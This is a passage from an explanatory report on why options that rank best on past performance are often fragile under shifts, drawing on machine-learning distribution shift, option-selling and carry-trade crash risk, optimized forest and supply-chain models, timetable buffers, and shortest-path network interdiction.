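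In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on shifted data. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset, and retrained the last layer of each many times with different random seeds and training lengths. For nearly all ten networks, the versions that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on shifted ones. When they used a method that makes the retrained versions rely on different features, the scores covered a wider range. Accuracy on both kinds of images then rose together up to a point, after which further gains on familiar images came with losses on shifted ones. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

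Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions Miller and colleagues reported, with a weaker correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted images than their other datasets. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could miss an inverse correlation because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the versions trained longest and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The remaining models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar images but very different accuracy on shifted ones. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best past score has no variation left in that score, so can't measure how it relates to performance after a shift.

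To explain the trade-off, Teney and colleagues use a linear model with invariant and spurious features. Invariant features determine the outcome in the same way in every environment. Spurious features are copies of the outcome plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between environments. Adding a spurious feature reduces the error on familiar data but increases it on shifted data if the noise changes enough. Reliance on spurious features corresponds to exposure b, with c and k both positive. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) found the calm-time reward in models trained on images of boats and trucks. When the spurious features were easier to learn, the models relied on them more and predicted familiar images better.

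The size of the shift corresponds to k. At c = 1, the correlation between V and S is 0.71 when k is 0, zero when k is 1 and −0.45 when k is 3. Teney and colleagues informally propose a similar ordering for prediction models, in which small shifts leave a positive correlation, larger ones can remove or reverse it, and extreme ones make every model do badly. The quality-and-exposure model does not reproduce the last pattern because it has no lower limit on values. But it does show why a test on a mild shift can be misleading, since the same options, with the same c, can keep their order under a small shift and reverse it under a larger one.

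### Taleb and Douady's definition and test

A planner that can measure exposure can estimate c from calm data by comparing the past performance of more and less exposed options. It can't estimate k that way, because k describes what happens in a regime it has no data from. Taleb and Douady's definition of fragility, which doesn't require a named shock, seems to avoid this problem.

Their measure of fragility is the rate at which losses beyond a stress level K grow with dispersion. For normally distributed outcomes, it reduces to (1 + u²)e^(−u²/2), where u is the distance from the centre to K in standard deviations. Suppose an option's outcomes are its exposure times a normally distributed condition with a standard deviation of 1, and K lies four units below the centre. An option with an exposure of 1 then has a fragility of 0.006, and one with an exposure of 2 has a fragility of 0.68. Doubling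 the exposure makes the option more than a hundred times as fragile because the stress level is now two standard deviations from the centre instead of four.

In the quality-and-exposure model, more exposure always means more fragility, but under Taleb and Douady's definition the order of options can depend on K ("Fragility is K-specific"). If K is only one unit below the centre, the less exposed option has a fragility of 1.21 and the more exposed one 1.10. A planner using this definition therefore has to decide first which outcomes count as very bad.

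The detection test works with any procedure that calculates an option's value from inputs the tester can change, and it doesn't require a probability distribution. The tester first checks how much the value changes when each input changes. If an input matters and the risk assessment treats it as fixed, the assessment has already failed. The tester then compares the value at the expected input with the average of the values at two inputs equally far above and below it. If the average is lower, the option loses more from a change in one direction than it gains from an equal change in the other.

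Taleb and Douady illustrate this with a government that forecasts a deficit of 200 billion, assuming 9% unemployment. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. The average is 312.5 billion, so a forecast that ignores the uncertainty about unemployment is 112.5 billion too low. For an airport, a tester would raise and lower traffic by 10% and compare the travel times. If extra traffic adds much more time than reduced traffic saves, Taleb and Douady consider the system overoptimized.

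The comparison of averages detects curvature, and the quality-and-exposure model has none. If z measures the severity of the shock, from 0 in calm conditions to 1 in the full shock, the simplest way to connect the two regimes is a straight line, a + cb − (c + k)bz. The average of the values at slightly higher and lower z then equals the value midway between them, even for an option that falls by 7 units. Only the initial sensitivity check reveals the exposure, because it gives the size of the fall, (c + k)b. The comparison can also fail for options that keep their value until they suddenly break, if the tested range ends before the breaking point. Taleb and Douady suggest extending the range step by step.

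In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) review ways to check whether a decision is sensitive to errors in the model behind it. These checks need a full probability model and a loss for every combination of decision and circumstance. The test by Taleb and Douady is easier to apply because it needs only the valuation and a list of inputs to vary. But the shock must affect one of those inputs, and Taleb and Douady acknowledge that the test cannot detect a variable missing from the model. For example, a navigation app that averages recorded travel times has no input for whether the bridge is open. Before running the test on the app's ranking, someone has to add that input and estimate how long each trip would take with the bridge closed.

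## Why do high performance and exposure so often come together?

A ranking based on past performance favours fragile options when exposure raises an option's value in calm periods. So far this report has assumed that exposure has this effect, which has two common causes. People pay others to take on rare losses, and those who take them on earn more than their rivals until a loss arrives. Slack also costs money, so an organization that removes it earns more than its rivals until it needs the slack.

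### Selling protection against a market fall

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 1,000 and a fund sells a one-month put with a strike of 930 for 5. If the index ends the month above 930, the option pays nothing and the fund keeps the 5. If the index drops to 900, the fund pays 30 and loses 25 overall. If it drops to 800, the fund pays 130 and loses 125, which is 25 months of premiums.

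Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how hard it is to judge a fund's risk from a decade of excellent returns. The fund did nothing but sell out-of-the-money puts. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, it would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999, with a gain in every year. The same sum in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have grown to $367 million. A ranking by returns would have put Lo's fund far ahead of the index, although running it took no skill in choosing shares.

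Investors often correct for risk with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns. This correction does not push option sellers down the ranking. *Option Strategies* cites a study by Coval and Shumway of a trade that sells an S&P 500 put and call together, both with strikes at the index's current level, and loses money if the index moves far in either direction. The trade earned 3.15% a week with a standard deviation of 19%, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.19, more than double the stock market's historical figure. *Option Strategies* also quotes a letter that the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer sent his investors after very large losses, in which he wrote that they had taken risks and had been successful for a long time.

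### The peso problem

In what economists call a peso problem, investors have good reason to fear an event that does not occur in the available data. The name comes from Mexico, where peso deposits in the early 1970s paid more interest than dollar deposits even though the exchange rate was fixed. Lending in pesos looked like an easy profit. Investors feared a devaluation, which came in 1976, but data ending in 1975 would have shown only the profit.

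A record that happens to contain no crash can greatly overstate a fund's performance. Suppose a fund's returns in ordinary months average 2% above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 3%, and each month there is a 1% chance of a crash in which it loses 60%. A record without a crash would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.3, but the long-run ratio is 0.7. The chance of eight years without a crash is 38%, so such a record would not be unusual.

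If the chance of a crash were 3.2% a month, the fund would earn nothing above the safe rate on average but would still have a 4% chance of going eight years without a crash. Among 100 such funds with independent crashes, about four would have clean records, and those four would probably lead any ranking. If instead each crash hit all the funds at once, there would be a 4% chance that all 100 records were clean. Investors would then see excellent results across the industry, and comparing funds would not reveal the crash risk.

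A fund's recorded return is still unbiased when averaged over all possible histories, because histories with too many crashes offset those with too few. But an investor sees only one history of each fund, and the funds that haven't crashed rank highest. This is the optimizer's curse with very lopsided errors, and shrinkage barely corrects it, as with the bridge's travel times.

### Carry trades and currency crashes

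In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. In November 2007, for example, an investor could borrow yen at 0.87% a year and invest in Australian dollars at 7.09% (slides by Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2008). If the exchange rate had stayed the same for a year, the trade would have earned the 6.22 percentage point difference. A fall of about 5.8% in the Australian dollar against the yen would have cancelled the gain.

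A standard theory, uncovered interest parity, predicts that currencies with high interest rates lose enough value on average to cancel the interest advantage. In practice they have tended to rise slightly, which makes the carry trade profitable on average. Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen (2009), in *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes*, examined whether the profit comes with a risk of crashes. They calculated the skewness of daily changes in the exchange rates of eight currencies against the US dollar within each quarter from 1986 to 2006. Negative skewness means the large moves are mostly falls.

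| Currency | Interest rate minus US rate, % per quarter | Average return on the trade, % per quarter | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand dollar | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.30 |
| Australian dollar | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.32 |
| British pound | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Norwegian krone | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.02 |
| Canadian dollar | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.14 |
| Euro (German mark before 1999) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Swiss franc | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.14 |
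| Japanese yen | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.32 |

Differences in interest rates account for 81% of the variation in skewness between the eight currencies. The correlation between average return and skewness, calculated from the rounded figures in the table, is about −0.9. The currencies with the highest average returns were also the most prone to sudden falls. Eight currencies are a small sample, but the returns include every crash in those two decades. A peso problem could still exist if investors feared a crash worse than any in the data.

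Brunnermeier and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to how speculators finance the trade. When speculators lose money, lenders may demand more collateral, which forces them to sell. Their selling pushes the currency down further and causes new losses. Gains don't start a similar spiral, so large falls are more common than large rises. Consistent with this explanation, crash risk was higher when speculators held larger positions, and carry trades tended to lose money in weeks when expected stock-market volatility rose. Currencies with similar interest rates also moved together. A carry trade's exposure therefore depends partly on how many other people have made it, so a recommendation that many people follow can make the trade more fragile.

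### When the extra return is fair pay

Even when a premium is fair pay for a risk that everyone understands, a ranking based on calm periods can favour the funds that take the risk. Suppose two funds are equally well run, but one also sells protection that brings in 1 every month and pays out 100 in one month out of a hundred. The price is fair, because the seller breaks even on average. But in any record without a payout, the fund that sells protection ranks above the other.

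Whether this harms investors depends on what they know and how much they can afford to lose. An insurance company with large reserves can sensibly sell protection at a small profit. Someone who picks the top-ranked fund for their retirement savings may be selling the same protection without knowing it.

Jurek's *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades* tests how much of the carry-trade profit is compensation for crash risk. From 1990 to 2008, carry trades in ten major currencies had a Sharpe ratio nearly twice that of the US stock market. When Jurek insured the trades against crashes with currency options and balanced them so that they did not depend on the dollar, their excess returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Insured trades that still depended on the dollar kept a positive but only weakly significant return. If insurance uses up the profit, then at market prices the profit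 was compensation for the crash risk.

This doesn't prove that the compensation was fair, because protection can cost more than the losses it covers. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that losses on carry trades raise the price of protection. These losses also lead speculators to reduce their positions, which makes another crash less likely. The price of protection thus rose while the risk was falling, although the researchers acknowledge that a peso problem may affect this estimate. For a planner, this means that part of a high return may be an insurance premium, whose size can be roughly estimated from the price of insuring the option. But many options that planners rank, such as roads and suppliers, have no market for that insurance.

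### A forest designed for the expected sparks

Cutting slack increases exposure, and the reward for doing so is a saving rather than a payment. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied how the most productive use of limited protection creates new weaknesses. They call the result highly optimized tolerance. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates it with a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If the cell holds a tree, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark may land.

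If the trees are planted at random, the yield rises with density until trees cover about 59% of a large grid. Beyond that density, one connected cluster spans the forest, and a single spark can destroy much of it. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can do far better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle assumed that most sparks land near one corner. They started with an empty 32-by-32 grid, repeatedly added a tree wherever it raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The firebreaks divided the forest into small blocks near the dangerous corner and large blocks where sparks were rare.

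A simpler forest shows what happens when sparks start landing in a different place. Suppose 600 trees stand in the west and 600 in the east, and the owner can afford enough firebreaks to create 20 blocks. In the past, 90% of sparks landed in the west. Under this pattern, the expected loss is lowest with 15 blocks of 40 trees in the west and 5 blocks of 120 in the east. A cautious owner might instead create 20 blocks of 60 trees each.

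| Share of sparks landing in the east | Trees burned per spark, optimized blocks | Trees burned per spark, equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the past) | 48 | 60 |
| 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 |
| 90% | 112 | 60 |

The optimized forest loses 12 fewer trees per spark than the other forest while the past pattern of sparks lasts. Both forests have the same number of firebreaks, but most of the optimized forest's are in the west. Once more than a quarter of the sparks land in the east, the optimized forest becomes the worse design. If sparks become equally common on both sides, the chance that a spark there starts a 120-tree fire rises from 10% to 50%.

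Carlson and Doyle describe a similar change in their own model. When sparks land uniformly on a forest designed for a concentrated pattern, the frequency of fires increases in proportion to their size, so large fires become more common than small ones. The design is also sensitive to flaws, since one tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire spread into the next block. In a randomly planted forest, one extra tree or a new pattern of sparks does not change the distribution of fires. In a longer paper, Carlson and Doyle (1999) report that adding design to a model of sand piles also brings high performance and extreme sensitivity to unexpected disturbances.

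A designed forest can be sensitive to change and still do better than an undesigned one. In the two-zone example, any spark would destroy all 1,200 trees in a forest without firebreaks, while the optimized forest would lose an average of 112 under the worst pattern in the table. In Carlson and Doyle's comparison under the expected sparks, the random forest had the fewest trees and the largest fires on average. Design can therefore improve performance and safety together at first. They conflict once the owner has made the easy improvements and can gain more only by taking protection away from places where fires have been rare.

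Carlson and Doyle's forest model shows that optimizing for past risks can create exposure to new ones. According to them, engineers commonly deal with this exposure by stopping short of the maximum yield. They emphasize that the forest is not a realistic model of any particular system, and it gives no estimate of how often optimization creates such exposure.

### Inventories in a supply chain

Firms can also save money by reducing their total slack, for instance by holding less stock. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which each firm makes one product and buys inputs from K other firms. One input cannot replace another, so the scarcest input limits production. In every period, each firm's productivity varies at random and independently of the others, and σ is the size of this variation.

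A second number, κ, describes how much stock firms try to hold. At κ = 0 they order only what they need for the next period, which is just-in-time production. At κ = 2 they aim for enough stock to keep producing for two more periods if deliveries stop. Some of the stock spoils each period.

Each value of σ has a critical level of κ. Above it, total output fluctuates around a steady level and shortages remain local. Below it, one firm's shortage leaves its customers short of inputs, then their customers run short, and eventually production stops everywhere. This happens even though no shock hits the economy as a whole. In simulations with six suppliers per firm and κ at 2.6, the economy was stable up to a σ of about 0.78.

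Martin and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which firms have many suppliers and nearly all stock spoils in each period. Let x be the stock that survives until the next period, measured in periods of production. Among K suppliers, the one with the worst change in productivity typically falls to a fraction e^(−2σ√(ln K)) of its previous level. If x times this fraction is above 1, the firm has enough stock to make up for the shortfall. If it is below 1, the shortfall grows from one period to the next. The critical stock is therefore

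x_c = e^(2σ√(ln K)).

With six suppliers, x_c is 1.31 periods of production at σ = 0.1, 1.71 at σ = 0.2 and 2.23 at σ = 0.3. A product with more inputs needs more stock of each, because the worst of many suppliers is usually worse than the worst of a few.

An economy just below the critical stock can look healthy for a long time. If σ_c is the largest variation that a given stock can absorb, the time to collapse is roughly σ_c/(σ − σ_c) periods. Collapse takes about two periods when σ is 50% above σ_c, but about 100 when it is 1% above. During most of that time, an analyst comparing firms by cost would see low stocks as a pure saving.

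Larger stocks are not always safer. With the simulations' settings, the steady state can become unstable even without shocks when κ exceeds 5. Above 20, the steady state no longer exists because replacing spoiled goods uses up too much production. When σ exceeds about 1, the economy collapses at any level of stock. The model leaves out prices and the cost of holding stock. Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards the critical level, but they do not simulate firms making that choice. Their argument is plausible because a firm that cuts its stock keeps all the saving, while its customers bear some of the resulting shortages.

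### Alternative suppliers

The danger of collapse can disappear if firms have enough alternative suppliers. Suppose a firm can choose among M suppliers for each of its K inputs and always buys from the one producing most. Each supplier's productivity falls in about half of all periods, so the probability that all M suppliers of an input do worse at the same time is 1/2^M. The expected number of such inputs is K/2^M, which is below 1 when M is greater than ln K/ln 2. For ten inputs the threshold is 3.32, so a firm needs four suppliers of each input. Even with fewer suppliers, the σ that the economy can tolerate grows roughly with the square root of M.

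The threshold describes a typical period. With ten inputs and four suppliers of each, there is a 48% chance in any period that all four suppliers of at least one input do worse than before. Firms need stocks to cover these cases. Martin and colleagues also assume that firms can switch suppliers immediately. If switching takes longer than the collapse, the alternative suppliers come too late to help.

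More important for a regime change, the calculation assumes that shocks to suppliers are independent. If four suppliers all ship through the same canal, its closure disrupts all four. Having several suppliers protects a firm well against a fire at one factory, but the firm may be just as exposed as before to a condition they all share.

### Delays and time buffers

Time can serve as slack in the same way as stock. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality*, study schedules in which each task has to wait for several earlier ones. A task inherits the worst of their delays, minus a time buffer B, and then adds a new random delay of its own. If i is a task and j runs over the K tasks it waits for, its delay τ at step t is

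τ_i(t) = max(0, max_j τ_j(t − 1) − B) + ε_i(t),

where ε_i(t) is the new delay. If the worst inherited delay is smaller than the buffer, the task starts on time.

Suppose two trains leave a station every hour, and each waits for passengers from both trains of the hour before. Each hour, one train has no new delay, and the other has a new delay that cycles through 4, 3, 5 and 4 minutes. The next table shows the delay of the more delayed train with two different buffers.

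| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New delay | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Total delay, 5-minute buffer | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Total delay, 3-minute buffer | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

With a buffer of 5 minutes, no delay carries over to the next hour. With 3 minutes, delays grow by an average of one minute an hour while the pattern continues. The critical buffer is 4 minutes, the average new delay of the later train. The average over both trains is only 2 minutes, so a planner who set the buffer by that average would make it much too short.

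A railway with a 10-minute buffer could cut it to 5 minutes without causing any extra delay. Cutting it to 4 minutes would still be safe, since the worst delay would remain at 5 minutes. Cutting it to 3 minutes would shorten the timetable by as much as each earlier one-minute cut, but delays would then accumulate without limit.

In the model by Moran and colleagues, new delays are random and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. For a very large number of tasks, the critical buffer B_c satisfies

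B_c e^(1 − B_c) = 1/K.

The critical buffer is 1 if each task waits for one other task, 2.68 if it waits for two and 3.99 if it waits for five. When the buffer B is below the critical value B_c, the mean delay grows by B_c − B at each step. In simulations of 10,000 tasks that each waited for five others, the critical buffer was lower, at about 3.67. Simulations that use connections from real networks also have a critical buffer. Moran and colleagues expect the transition to change if extreme delays are much more likely.

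Near the critical buffer, delays begin to arrive in large waves that take longer to die out. In the supply-chain model, volatility also increases as stocks approach the critical level. A planner who tracks the size and duration of disruptions may therefore notice the danger while average performance still looks good.

*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives an example of a collapse that comes without warning. A restaurant's guests come mainly because it is popular, and they would pay up to 50 to eat there when it is full. The owner can raise the price to 50 without losing anyone, so the most profitable price is right at the limit. At 51 some guests leave, which makes the restaurant less attractive to the others, and soon it is empty. Going back to 50 doesn't help, because no one wants to pay that much to eat in an empty restaurant. Sales records from before the last increase would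 show only rising profits.

### Do real systems operate close to the limit?

These models explain why removing slack can improve performance until it suddenly causes large losses. They do not show that real firms or railways are near that point. The 2024 review *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* says that short-sighted local cost-cutting "may unwittingly push the whole system into criticality". Bouchaud describes a cycle in which operators reduce their buffers until a major breakdown, regulators step in, and the process starts again. Crises are very rare when buffers are just above the critical level, which tempts operators to cut further.

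Bouchaud calls the models he reviews "toy models" and acknowledges that there is no "smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction that data have clearly confirmed. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, claims more broadly that high-performing systems tend to be unstable while low-performing ones tend to last. He presents this as an abstract description of a recurring pattern, and it would need a separate test in each field.

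If the sizes of a system's disruptions follow a power law, the system may be near its critical point. Under a power law, most events are small, but very large ones are far more common than under a normal distribution. Carlson and Doyle warn against relying on this sign alone, because their designed forests also produce power laws despite being much denser than a random forest at its critical point. A power law in the sizes of blackouts or traffic jams could therefore come from eroded safety margins, from careful design for familiar risks, or from something else.

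Martin and colleagues cite more direct evidence from France. During the supply disruptions of the Covid-19 pandemic, firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost considerably more output than firms with larger stocks and more suppliers. This supports the claim that firms with less slack lose more in a shock, but it does not establish that the firms with low stocks had been more profitable before the pandemic. Some may have held little stock because they were short of cash, and those firms would not have ranked high on past profits.

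## How much damage does closing one link do to an optimized network?

Stocks absorb shocks in a firm, time buffers absorb them in a timetable, and alternative roads absorb them in a road network. Anyone with a map and travel times can calculate how much of a closure the alternative roads absorb by removing a link and comparing the fastest remaining route with the old one. Researchers also study network interdiction, a harsher version in which an attacker with a limited budget cuts or lengthens the links whose loss does the most harm.

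### The attacker's problem

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, gave the problem a form that researchers still use. Suppose link k takes c_k minutes and an attack on it adds d_k minutes. Let x_k be 1 if the attacker hits link k and 0 otherwise, and let y_k be 1 if the traveller uses it. The attacker's problem is then

max over x of [ min over y of Σ_k (c_k + d_k x_k) y_k ].

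The attacks in x must fit the budget, and the links in y must form a path from the origin s to the destination t. The attacker moves first, then the traveller sees which links are damaged and takes the shortest remaining path.

Checking every possible attack is impractical. A network with 1,000 links has about 8 trillion different sets of five links, and each would need its own shortest-path calculation. Israeli and Wood avoid this by replacing the traveller's minimization with an equivalent maximization, known as its dual. Give each junction i a label π_i, set the label of the origin to zero, and require for every link k from i to j that

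π_j ≤ π_i + c_k + d_k x_k.

If we add up these inequalities along any path from s to t, π_t can't exceed the travel time of that path, so it can't exceed the shortest travel time from s to t. The true shortest travel times from s satisfy all the inequalities, so the largest possible π_t equals the shortest travel time to t. Similarly, if the junctions are knots and the roads are strings, the farthest you can pull two knots apart is the length of the shortest chain of strings between them.

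The attacker was already maximizing, so the two steps merge into the single problem of choosing x and π together to maximize π_t. This is a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose software can solve. Israeli and Wood also developed faster methods that break the problem into smaller pieces.

In the three-route example, let x be 1 if the attacker closes the bridge. The conditions on the label of the city are

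π ≤ 30 + 90x, π ≤ 36 + 9x, and π ≤ 40.

The largest possible π is 30 when x = 0 and 40 when x = 1. The closure adds 10 minutes because drivers switch to the ring road. The 9 minutes added to the valley road represent congestion from diverted traffic. The basic model leaves this out, since an attack in that model lengthens only the link it hits. Without the congestion, drivers would switch to the valley road and the closure would add only 6 minutes.

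### Ten minutes or ninety

Drivers committed to the bridge lose 90 minutes from the same closure. The interdiction model leaves this loss out because it has no drivers on the bridge after the closure. In the first condition, its answer would still be 40 if we replaced the 90 with 10 or 4,000. If a share f of the drivers is committed, the average loss is 10 + 80f minutes, which is 18 minutes when one driver in ten is committed and 50 when half are.

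The difference comes from who moves first. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) describes the same distinction for flows, such as goods moving through a network. In the usual problem, the attacker removes links and the operator then sends as much as possible through what is left. In a related problem, the operator must route the flow before the attacker removes anything, so it looks for a routing that holds up well whichever links fail. A planner whose users can't easily change their choices faces this second problem, which standard interdiction studies don't address.

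For travellers who can switch routes, the damage from losing a link is the difference in travel time between the best route and the best route that avoids the link. A faster bridge widens this gap but doesn't lengthen the trip during a closure. It does harm when it leads people to give up alternatives. Suppose the owner of a 38-minute ferry shuts it down because everyone takes the bridge. Ordinary travel times don't change, but in every later closure, travellers who switch take 2 minutes longer than they would have by ferry.

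Travellers may also be free to switch but unsure which route is best. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four paths, whose costs are 9, 8, 8 and 8.01. The first three share their last link. For a traveller who always finds the lowest-cost path, cutting that link is the most damaging single attack, although it raises the cost only from 8 to 8.01. For a traveller who can't tell the paths apart and picks one at random, the same cut lowers the average cost from about 8.25 to 8.01, because it removes the path with cost 9.

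Gutfraind and colleagues model such travellers with a parameter λ. At each junction, the probability of taking a link is proportional to e^(−λz), where z is how much longer the best route through that link is than the best route overall. Travellers choose at random when λ = 0 and always take the shortest path when λ is very large. With λ = 0.1 per minute, drivers in the three-route example average 33.6 minutes in calm conditions and 41.9 during a closure that they know about. The closure adds only 8.3 minutes to their average trip, compared with 10 for drivers who always choose correctly, but they are slower in both conditions. The increase is smaller because some of them were already taking the other roads, which are slower, when the bridge was open.

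### One closure and many

Finding the most damaging single closure is easy. Only links on the current shortest path matter, because closing any other link leaves that path open. In a network with n junctions, the path has at most n − 1 links. A table of the best known running times in *A Simple Optimal Algorithm for Directed Multi-Failure Replacement Paths* (Harada and Terao, 2026) includes a 1980s algorithm for two-way roads. It finds how closing each link, one at a time, affects a trip between two places, in time proportional to at most m + n log n, where m is the number of links. A standard method takes about that long to find one shortest path. A planner that can recommend a route can therefore also report, with little extra computation, how long the trip would take if any one of the route's links closed.

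The same reasoning limits the work for several closures. A second closure matters only if it is on the best detour around the first, so at most about n² pairs need to be examined, and about nᶠ sets of f closures. Harada and Terao's algorithm calculates the distances for all of them in time proportional to nᶠ when f is 4 or more. No algorithm can scale better in the worst case, because the output can contain that many distances. With 1,000 junctions, it could contain a million for pairs of closures and a trillion for sets of four.

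Testing links one at a time can't show the damage from closing several together, because the effects don't simply add up. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a network with five junctions and ten one-way links. The shortest distances between all ordered pairs of junctions sum to 81. Closing one particular link adds 19 to this sum and closing another adds 14, but closing both adds 39 rather than 33. The distance from junction 4 to junction 5, for example, is normally 6. Closing only the first link leaves it at 6 and closing only the second raises it to 8, but closing both raises it to 13 because the detour around the second link uses the first.

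If the attacker's budget is part of the problem and may be large, interdiction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Croella and colleagues show that this holds even if the destination always stays reachable. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard even to guarantee an attack that makes the route more than half as long as the worst attack would. *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (Lee, 2016) gives a stronger result that depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to satisfy most of a large set of simple constraints. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an attack within any constant factor of the worst one, even if the algorithm may close several times as many links.

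These results concern the hardest networks, and many other cases are solvable. How easily a case can be solved depends largely on how the program represents a closed link. The usual method adds a penalty to the link's travel time. Travellers in the model keep using closed links if the penalty is too small, and the calculation slows down if it is too large. To find limits on the answer, solvers first allow fractional attacks, which only partly close links. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, spreading one closure over 100 roads adds 10 minutes to each. The resulting limit is far above the damage any real attack could do.

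Croella and colleagues worked out the smallest penalties that still give correct answers. In the three-route example, a 10-minute penalty on the bridge would be enough. They then derived slightly larger penalties that are quick to compute, and tested them on 229 problems that counted the distances between all pairs of junctions. With a time limit of 30 minutes per problem, the solver finished 190, compared with 52 when every link had the same large penalty. A planner who uses a quick search instead learns only that the worst case is at least as bad as the attack the search found.

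### An attacker the traveller can't see

Travellers often have to choose a route before they know which road has failed. Suppose two routes take 30 and 36 minutes, and an attacker adds 60 minutes to one of them. Neither the traveller nor the attacker can see which route the other has chosen that day.

| Traveller's plan | Attack on the fast route | Attack on the slow route | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
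| Always the fast route | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Always the slow route | 36 | 96 | 96 |
| Each route half the time | 63 | 63 | 63 |

If the traveller takes the fast route with probability q, the average trip takes 36 + 54q minutes when the attacker hits the fast route and 96 − 66q when the attacker hits the slow one. Both averages are 63 minutes at q = 0.5. Any other q makes one of them larger, so an even split has the lowest worst case. The attacker's best strategy is to hit the fast route 55% of the time. Both routes then average 63 minutes, so the traveller can't shorten the average trip by changing q.

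The faster route gets only half the trips because the attack adds the same delay to either route, so only an even split makes the attacker indifferent between them. The difference in speed leads the attacker to target the fast route more often. Splitting trips makes sense only if the possible delay is longer than the 6-minute difference between the routes. With a 5-minute delay, always taking the fast route would take at most 35 minutes, which is still less than the slow route takes without an attack.

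A visible attack would do much less damage. A traveller who knew which route was affected would take the other one and need at most 36 minutes. Without that knowledge, the worst case is 90 minutes for someone who always takes the fast route and 63 on average for someone who mixes the two routes.

The guaranteed 63 minutes is an average, so a traveller who alternates at random still has some trips of 90 or 96 minutes. If a planner instead sends half of a large group along each route, an attack delays only the half on the attacked route. Without an attack, the split raises the average trip from 30 minutes to 33, and only the people on the slower route travel longer.

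### Attackers and chance

*A game theory approach to measuring the performance reliability of transport networks* (Bell, 2000) proposes a game between a traveller and an "evil entity" that decides how well each link performs. Most roads close because of accidents, weather or repairs, not because someone picked them to do the most harm. But earlier methods needed to know how often each link suffers delays, and Bell points out that this information is often missing.

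The game is useful even without failure probabilities. A fixed plan's average travel time is taken over days with one of the possible attacks and days with none, so it can't exceed the time under the worst attack. The even split therefore averages at most 63 minutes, and the fast route at most 90, however often each route fails.

The bound can be far above the damage that occurs. If each route has a 5% chance of the 60-minute delay, the fast route averages 33 minutes, the slow one 39 and the even split 36. A traveller who split trips evenly to prepare for an attacker would therefore average 3 minutes more per trip than one who always took the fast route. When delays happen by chance, the fast route has the better average unless its probability of delay exceeds the slow route's by more than 10 percentage points, and the even split never has a better average than both single routes.

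The bound also assumes that random events do no more damage than the attacker could. If a storm delays both routes by 60 minutes, the even split averages 93 minutes, well above the bound. A planner should check whether one cause could close more links than the attacker's budget allows before relying on a worst-case figure.

Schmöcker and Fonzone (2015) suggest that travellers should first judge whether their choice of route affects the likelihood of an incident. If it doesn't, they are playing against nature and can weigh risks, averages or possible regret. If it might, a cautious traveller can treat the choice as a game against a demon. A deliberate attack on busy routes is the clearest case, but crashes that become more frequent as traffic grows would have some of the same effect.

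Some versions of the game use several demons, each damaging a link. Szeto's *Cooperative Game Approaches to Measuring Network Reliability Considering Paradoxes* reports the criticism that these demons can miss the worst case because they don't cooperate. Suppose closing either of two parallel bridges delays no one, but closing both delays travellers by an hour. A demon acting alone gains nothing by closing the first bridge, so both demons may attack other links and do less damage. An analyst who wants a true upper bound on the damage needs a single attacker that chooses all the links.

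### Forty American cities

Interdiction analysis measures the damage to a given network, but not whether networks that work well in normal conditions suffer more from closures. *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks* (Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues, 2017) examines this question with a model of the roads in 40 US urban areas.

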